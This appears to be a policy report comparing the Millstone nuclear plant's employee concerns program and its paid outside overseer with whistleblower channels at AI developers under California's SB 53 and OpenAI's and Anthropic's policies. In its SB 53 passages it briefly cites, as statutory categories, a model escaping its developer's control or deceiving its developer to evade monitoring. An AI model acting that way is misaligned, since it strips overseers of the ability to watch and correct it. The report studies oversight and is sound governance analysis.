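Little Harbor measured a 0.2 rise in workers' confidence, from 4.3 in summer 1997 to 4.5 in February 1998. Its charts also showed a score of 3.3 for mid-1996, but that figure came from asking workers in summer 1997 how they had felt a year earlier. People who are pleased with a change may remember the past as worse than it seemed at the time, so the charts may overstate the improvement.

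The summer score also shows that a general question can reveal little about a program. Workers rated their confidence that the plant would resolve safety concerns at an average of 4.3 out of 5 when half of the ECP's users would not have gone back to it. The share of users who would use it again later rose to 88 percent. This is better evidence that the program improved because it comes from people who had used it, but Little Harbor questioned only a selected number of them.

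In 1997 the company identified 33 "focus areas", meaning groups or events where people were unable or unwilling to raise or resolve issues. By March 1998 the count had fallen to nine. But the company had stopped listing areas where it intervened early, and NRC staff warned that the number might no longer be a useful indicator.

In April 1998 the employee concerns program received 20 concerns, six of them anonymous and two confidential. David Amerine, the vice president responsible for the program, told the commissioners that workers had shifted from confidential to anonymous reports. He thought this showed that fear of retaliation had subsided, because people who wanted an answer no longer asked for confidentiality. Shirley Jackson, who chaired the NRC, replied, "Statistics can be read many ways." The shift could also mean that some workers had stopped trusting the program with their names.

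### Paying the overseer

The company had nominated Little Harbor, paid it and might have wanted to hire it again. The contract barred the firm from working at any Northeast Utilities facility for 12 months after the order ended, so that it would not write overly positive reports to win future work.

The bar did not last. In *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, Travers (1999) writes that Little Harbor told a public meeting in November 1998 that it would support an NRC decision to end the oversight. Two weeks later the company asked the NRC to end it and said it wanted to keep using the firm for periodic assessments. Travers, who had succeeded Callan as head of the NRC's staff, did not object. He thought the firm had been independent and critical for 20 months, and some local people wanted it to stay.

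This probably did not distort the reports that mattered most. In 1997 and early 1998 Little Harbor repeatedly gave its client ratings that stood in the way of a restart, when every month of shutdown was costly. But a bar on future work protects independence only if the overseer expects it to hold, and the next overseer will know that a company and its regulator can agree to lift it. The company could have hired a different firm for the later assessments, though it would have lost people the workers already knew.

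An overseer that earns fees as long as the problems continue also has a reason to keep finding them. Little Harbor's president, John Beck, told the NRC that the firm should leave when it no longer made a difference. That test is reasonable, but an overseer is poorly placed to apply it to itself. Under the order, the NRC had the authority to decide when the firm could leave.

Little Harbor's closeness to the company was another risk. The firm advised the company on how to improve and then graded the result, so it was partly judging its own advice. Rosemary Bassilakis of the Citizens Awareness Network called this "hand-holding" and thought the firm, whose leaders were former utility executives, favored management.

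### What people around the plant thought

The commissioners heard from local groups and workers on May 1, 1998, before deciding on the restart. John Markowicz, vice chairman of a state advisory council on nuclear energy, had attended about 90 percent of the more than 100 meetings the council had monitored. The council at first questioned Little Harbor's independence. After almost 16 months, it believed the firm had carried out the order credibly, but it considered the improvement fragile.

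Katz and Bassilakis thought the standard was too low. The company had only barely met the retaliation criterion, and not until April, so one bad incident could make it fail again after the reactor had restarted. They wanted at least six months of passing grades before any restart. Susan Perry-Luxton of the Citizens Regulatory Commission, another local group, was still getting about two calls a week from workers with concerns. One had told her that workers avoided Little Harbor because it was "in bed with the utility."

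Guy Mendenhall, a retired submarine captain who had worked in quality oversight at Millstone, challenged the interviews. Workers feared for their jobs, he said, and "we've taught them how to say the words." On his last day at the plant, in February 1998, he had reported a weakness in how it handled problems with test equipment. Because he was leaving, he named a colleague for the company to consult. The company closed the report without speaking to the colleague and acknowledged the problem only after Mendenhall raised it at a public NRC meeting.

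His case is a better reason for doubt than his opinion of the interviews, because it concerns what happened to an actual report. But that report went through the corrective action program, not the ECP. Lochbaum made a similar distinction. He had no reason to dispute Little Harbor's view that the ECP was ready, though he compared the firm to "training wheels" and wanted it to stay after the restart. He was more worried about repairs. Of the company responses he examined, engineers hired to check the plant's design had sent back about 20 percent as inadequate.

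Other workers came to defend the company. Harry Blank spoke for four people who had lost their jobs in January 1996 after raising safety concerns. Kenyon had since rehired them, and one now worked in the ECP. Another group had collected 1,553 signatures in less than 36 hours for a statement of confidence in management, and over $4,000 for a newspaper advertisement. The rehired workers' support carries some weight because they had good reason to distrust the company, but they also depended on it for their jobs again. A petition praising management is weaker evidence because frightened workers may sign it to avoid standing out.

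### The restart and the end of the order

The commissioners authorized the restart of one reactor, Unit 3, in June 1998, and it began running again in July. Little Harbor stayed on, and NRC staff visited about every three weeks. In August an NRC team found that the improvements had held but listed eight matters that needed another look. They included a personnel dispute inside the ECP, a planned sitewide reorganization, and the question of who would oversee the work environment once Little Harbor left.

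The employee panel, also on the list, had struggled to find a suitable role, and the team thought it was overtaxed. Travers concluded that the company had originally given it too much to do. Under a new charter signed in November 1998, the panel kept its oversight of the ECP and its reviews of harassment cases, but its surveys were to move to another office. The company also planned to have human resources investigate personnel complaints that came to the ECP. That plan had made little progress by October, and the two offices did not always cooperate in sharing information.

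In January 1999 Travers recommended ending the order. Surveys and case statistics had shown no backsliding, and the NRC had been receiving substantially fewer allegations for four or five months. Travers still saw "some fragility" and thought further inspections and outside audits would be useful.

The commissioners took up the recommendation a week later. The NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999) shows that the agency's own conduct was also in question. Its inspector general had just reported on how NRC staff had handled harassment complaints at Millstone, and some critics accused the agency of a whitewash. Jackson had directed the staff to review the report and propose corrections. The agency did not expect to decide on a penalty for the valve case until the commissioners had dealt with the order.

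By then the company had replaced the officers on loan from other utilities with permanent staff. It was also choosing its other managers partly on their record of supporting a safety conscious work environment. The order ended in 1999. The company planned to replace the continuous overseer with internal checks and periodic outside assessments.

### How much the program contributed

The order of events helps to separate the effects of the new managers from those of the NRC, though no one can rerun the repair without either.

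By summer 1997 workers expressed high confidence that the plant would resolve safety concerns, but the ECP was handling its cases badly, so it is unlikely to have produced that confidence. The new managers and the NRC's intervention are more plausible causes. Over the following months the ECP changed how it worked, while Kenyon remained in charge, the reactors stayed shut and the NRC kept watching. The share of users who would go back to the program rose from 50 to 88 percent. That gain probably came from the changes to the program and from an overseer that kept pointing out its faults.

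The valve case suggests that new leadership was not enough either. Kenyon publicly supported people who raised concerns, but managers below him still retaliated against two contractors. A review board addressed this weakness by examining decisions before they took effect.

The improvement may have depended on the shutdown, because managers have less reason to resent a worker who delays the schedule when the plant isn't selling electricity. The restart partly tested this. The results held up after July 1998, but only one of the three reactors was running, and the NRC and Little Harbor were still there. The NRC's recent counts of allegations from Millstone are low, but they can't show whether the improvement depended on the shutdown, because they date from about 25 years later and the plant has a different owner.

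### An order for the repair

A single case can't establish which steps are essential. Still, several of Millstone's setbacks came from doing things late, and they suggest the following order:

1. Replace or overrule the managers who ignored earlier warnings. Millstone had known about its problems since at least 1991, and a new office under the same executives would probably have failed like the old one.
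2. Survey workers before changing anything else. Little Harbor's first interviews took place eight months after the order, which is why it had to rely on people's memories of 1996. The survey should include contractors' workers in proportion to their numbers.
3. Start reviewing discipline before encouraging people to speak up. Millstone's review board finalized its charter about ten months after work on the new program began, and the valve dismissals happened in between.
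4. Let workers design the program, including some who have had bad experiences, and agree on how to measure success before it opens. Millstone did the first part well but had to add the measures later.
5. Have an outsider read all the closed cases within the first six months and ask users whether they would come back. At Millstone this revealed failures that general questions about confidence had missed.
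6. Withdraw the extra staff and outside oversight gradually, after the plant has returned to normal operation. The local critics' demand for six months of good results before restarting would have given the program more margin, but only a running plant could show whether managers would still listen when a concern threatened production.

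## Building such a channel at an AI developer

The companies that train the most capable AI models are now setting up internal channels for safety concerns. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest of them to have one. The NRC never required this of nuclear plants. The AI developers covered by the law must accept and answer anonymous reports, but they can exclude contractors and choose where in the company to put the channel.

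### What California requires

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests in late January 2026, but that count is almost a year old.

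A large developer has three duties toward "covered employees," meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents:

1. It must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which they can report anonymously.
2. It must update the person who reported every month on the investigation and on what the company has done.
3. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses.

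The third duty goes beyond anything the NRC asked of licensees. It also means more executives read each report, and a detailed report from a small team can reveal who made it.

The process has to accept reports from employees who believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

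Suppose a tester thinks that colleagues ran a model's biological weapons test so badly that its reassuring result is not evidence of safety. The tester would struggle to show that this endangers more than 50 people. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the developer promised a proper test in its framework, the tester can report a violation of the law without estimating deaths.

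It is less clear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Other employees still have some protection under an older California law, which covers anyone who reports a legal violation to the government or to someone in the company who can correct it.

Contractors have no such protection. A California State Assembly analysis lists their removal from the whistleblower provisions among the changes to the bill. Developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behavior, so the person who ran the biological test might not have been an employee. Most nuclear programs cover contractors' workers, but California allows any developer to exclude them.

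The provisions on retaliation are stronger. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and it must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. A judge could therefore order something close to the holding period that the NRC staff decided not to require. But LawAI points out that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for violating the whistleblower protections, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

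LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to report anonymously under SB 53, but is protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe what they report. A sincere employee with thin evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies them and retaliates. The law doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to identify them, which would not be hard if only four people ran the relevant test.

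### Europe and Washington

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) summarizes the European Union's whistleblower rules in an appendix, which applies in member states where OpenAI has 50 or more employees. The rules protect contractors, subcontractors, former employees and job applicants. Unless the law requires it, OpenAI may not reveal who made a report, or details that point to that person, without their explicit consent. Going to the press can be lawful in limited circumstances, for example if the worker has already reported the problem and nobody acted in time. SB 53, by contrast, does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

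The European protection covers possible breaches of EU law, so a worker who raises a safety concern about something that breaks no rule may have less protection than this list suggests. OpenAI's appendix does not specify which AI rules count.

As of January 2026, Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill meant to fill gaps in federal law, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI, a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, also warns them about a Supreme Court ruling on the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report to the federal securities regulator. Under that ruling, the act's ban on retaliation does not protect workers who reported only within their company. A 1984 Fifth Circuit ruling left Charles Atchison, the inspector at Comanche Peak, similarly unprotected.

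Congress could also weaken California's protections, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a draft bill by the AI developer Anthropic, which leaked in 2026, would have preempted a great deal of state law. It is unclear whether the draft would have preempted SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

### What the companies have published

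By January 2026 OpenAI had published what AIWI judged to be the most comprehensive policy of any frontier developer. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024, and the compliance team can write back without learning who they are. OpenAI says it cannot see any metadata that would identify them. They may also go to an outside authority without telling the company.

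OpenAI's next steps depend on how it classifies the report. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the report was about retaliation, the company may contact the worker again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

OpenAI reviews an "AI safety concern" differently. Its compliance team consults experts to determine whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. The team can pass the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this is "not considered a formal investigation." It promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review is over, but sets no deadline.

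The tester's report describes misconduct if a manager knowingly skipped a step that company policy required, but a safety concern if the team honestly thought the step was unnecessary. The tester may not know which happened. The compliance team can close a safety concern by finding that the right people considered the question. OpenAI's approach makes sense when experts disagree about a risk that nobody can measure, and OpenAI says that such concerns are best discussed during normal work. But an ECP investigating a pump has to find out whether the pump works. Someone reviewing who made a decision can find nothing wrong with the procedure even though the test was worthless.

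OpenAI asks contractors' workers to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. A worker with a complaint about that employer would have to start there. TVA's arrangement in 2006 let such workers go straight to TVA.

AIWI found no appeal process in OpenAI's policy, no performance figures and no explanation of how independent the compliance team is. The policy also lacks explicit commitments to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do these things without saying so, but workers can't rely on practices they don't know about.

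In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers only suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), anonymous reports pass through an outside reporting service to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The officer should understand the reports quickly. But a violation of the scaling policy may well reflect on the officer, and a worker may not know whether the officer approved the decision in question until after making the report.

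AIWI credits Anthropic as the first frontier developer to promise monitoring and outside reviews of its system, though the company had not said what it would measure. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other routes for workers: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) compares what eight developers make public but does not include Microsoft, so Microsoft's arrangements remain unknown.

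### Who has asked for more

In 2024, current and former employees asked for a stronger channel, a "verifiable anonymous process" that would carry concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to independent organizations. In their open letter, which VentureBeat covered in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, they also asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism about risks. SB 53 now ensures that directors of large developers see internal reports, but it doesn't send those reports to anyone outside.

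*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) advised the state's governor to treat whistleblower protections as a key source of information about AI companies, alongside outside evaluations. After California enacted SB 53, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticized the law but welcomed its protection of internal reports.

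AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish their policies, with more than 35 signatories. In its appeal to the companies, AIWI says that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust these policies, but it gives no figures. As a next step, it wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often retaliation occurs and whether users are satisfied. These measures are close to the indicators the NRC suggested in 2005 and would have the same problems. For example, AIWI treats the share of anonymous reports as a sign of trust, but a rise in that share at Millstone was ambiguous.

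Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 AI developers on 65 criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. Seven of the 12 got zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Microsoft and two other companies mentioned a related role but didn't describe it in detail. The scores measure only what companies wrote in their frameworks, and some may do more in practice.

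The next table makes a narrower comparison between the nuclear design choices and the AI rules and policies. It is based on those documents, not on an earlier study of both industries. It omits Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft because every entry for them would be "unknown."

| Choice | Nuclear programs | SB 53 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Varies; TVA's went to a vice president above the plants | No rule, but directors see reports quarterly | Compliance team; its independence is unknown | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president |
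| Anonymity | Almost universal by 1993 | Compulsory | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside service |
| Contractors | Most programs cover them | No protection | Yes, but some reports go to their employer first | Unclear |
| Who investigates | ECP staff, line management or outsiders | No rule | Compliance and experts review safety concerns | Unknown |
| Feedback | Almost universal by 1993 | Monthly | At the end of a safety review; no deadline | Unknown |
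| Appeal | The NRC suggests one | No rule | None in the policy | Unknown |
| Published counts | NRC allegations by site; few internal counts | Yearly total of reports to the state, from 2027 | None promised | None promised; some figures shared informally |
| Outside review | NRC inspections; an overseer at Millstone | No rule | None in the policy | Promised, without details |

On paper, the AI channels match the nuclear programs on anonymity. They are weakest on appeals and on letting outsiders see how the system performs. However, the nuclear column describes an industry with decades of practice, and its programs varied a good deal in their results.

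### What surrounds a nuclear program

A nuclear program relies on other arrangements around it, and AI workers have some of these in part.

#### A regulator with inspectors on site

Under SB 53, AI employees can call the attorney general's hotline, and companies must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the law provides no on-site inspectors like those the NRC stations at nuclear plants. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. It also found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over these risks.

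Anthropic has begun bringing in outsiders it chooses itself. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can speak directly to employees and report incidents, but no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it. In October the company gave similar access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

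The METR arrangement has some advantages over the one at Millstone, where the company paid its overseer. Anthropic does not pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI had not yet announced a similar plan. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove certain categories of information. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that these include material covered by attorney-client privilege. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. A similar right would have been useful at TVA, which used the same privilege to keep its lawyers' instructions to the ECP from the public.

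Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on risk. This makes METR's six people at the company the closest thing employees of AI developers have to resident inspectors. But METR can't order a repair or fine anyone, and the arrangement depends on Anthropic's consent. METR is also not among the recipients that SB 53 names, so an employee who tells METR's staff about a problem relies mainly on Anthropic's goodwill.

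#### A statute that covers internal reports

Covered employees in California who report concerns internally are better protected than Atchison was. SB 53 expressly protects reports to a superior or to another covered employee with authority to investigate, much as the nuclear statute has protected internal reports since 1992. But SB 53 protects fewer people than the nuclear statute does, and only for reports of violations or very large dangers. Elsewhere in the United States, a worker may depend on the company's promise not to retaliate. AIWI warns that such promises may not be enforceable, because standard employment contracts let companies dismiss staff at will.

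#### An ordinary system for logging faults

The counterparts to a reactor's corrective action program are everyday discussions at OpenAI and a forum for suggestions at Anthropic. Neither company's published policy describes a system that ranks every reported fault and keeps the report open until someone has checked the repair, although their engineers may well use one.

SB 53 doesn't require such a log either. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but a badly run test doesn't count as one. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

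Without a log, a concern raised at a meeting may leave no record. If the tester later alleged retaliation, they would have trouble proving that they had raised the concern or that their manager knew about it. The people running the confidential channel would also have no record of concerns raised in the ordinary way to compare with their own cases. If they received an unusual cluster of reports from one team, they would have trouble telling whether the team was frightened or just had nowhere else to write things down.

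#### Limits that say what counts as a problem

A reactor's license sets limits that its owner can't change on its own. If a pump falls outside them, the technician and the supervisor can argue about the measurement, but they don't need to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

AI developers set their own limits in their safety frameworks. SB 53 gives those limits some legal force, since a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer can revise the framework but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. All 12 developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If a framework promises testing "as appropriate,"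 a tester will struggle to show that a bad test violated the framework.

This vagueness can make a concern hard to resolve. An investigator can check whether a promised test took place, but deciding whether the result was good enough for a release may depend on a standard the company never wrote down. The people who made the original decision may be the only ones with authority to say what that standard was.

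Some concerns are broader than any framework. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had not seen the company compromise safety but feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. Mills does not report whether he had raised this within Anthropic, so his resignation is not evidence that its channel failed. But it is hard to see how any investigator could have closed the case, because the concern was about future lapses and one company can't remove the pressure by itself.

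Coxon also left two months before any of his equity vested. If an AI developer's holding period continued an employee's salary but stopped their shares from vesting, speaking up could still cost the employee a lot of money.

### Is the channel too weak, or needed more?

One argument against relying on an internal channel is that managers at Millstone did little about known problems until the NRC issued its order. An AI developer that ignores its channel faces no comparable order. Even if directors receive the reports every quarter, as SB 53 requires, they may put the release date ahead of the concerns raised.

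Using an internal channel can also expose people to retaliation. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for published policies, cites data from the securities regulator's whistleblower program showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem internally. AIWI cites figures from the same regulator showing that 95 percent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally first. If the three-quarters figure held for all whistleblowers, those who first reported internally would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of those who didn't. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures describe different groups. Part of the difference must also arise because an employer can't punish a report it never hears about. Even so, AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally.

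AI employees need an internal channel more than nuclear plant workers do because they have fewer alternatives. If a nuclear plant's ECP is useless, a technician can still file a corrective action report or call the NRC. An AI employee may have to choose between calling a state hotline with no clear technical expertise, contacting a newspaper without explicit protection under SB 53, and resigning. As *Call on AI Companies* argues, many of the risks are visible only to people inside the company, so the public may not learn of them unless those people have somewhere to report them. The NRC prefers internal reports for a similar reason.

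This reply is right that people need a channel, but that need doesn't make the channel any stronger. The people who most need it are also most at risk if it fails, because they have nowhere else to take the concern. The argument therefore supports building a channel only if the company is honest about the channel's limits. A policy that sounds as protective as a nuclear program could persuade the tester to report under their own name, even though the law protects them much less than it protects nuclear workers.

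An AI developer could supply some of the missing arrangements itself, though not a regulator with the power to order a repair. It could immediately start a fault log and replace "as appropriate" with a specific test and a result that would stop a release. An investigator would then have something to check, and the tester would have a record to point to. The company could also give its outside evaluators the right to receive employees' concerns directly and to publish how the company responded.
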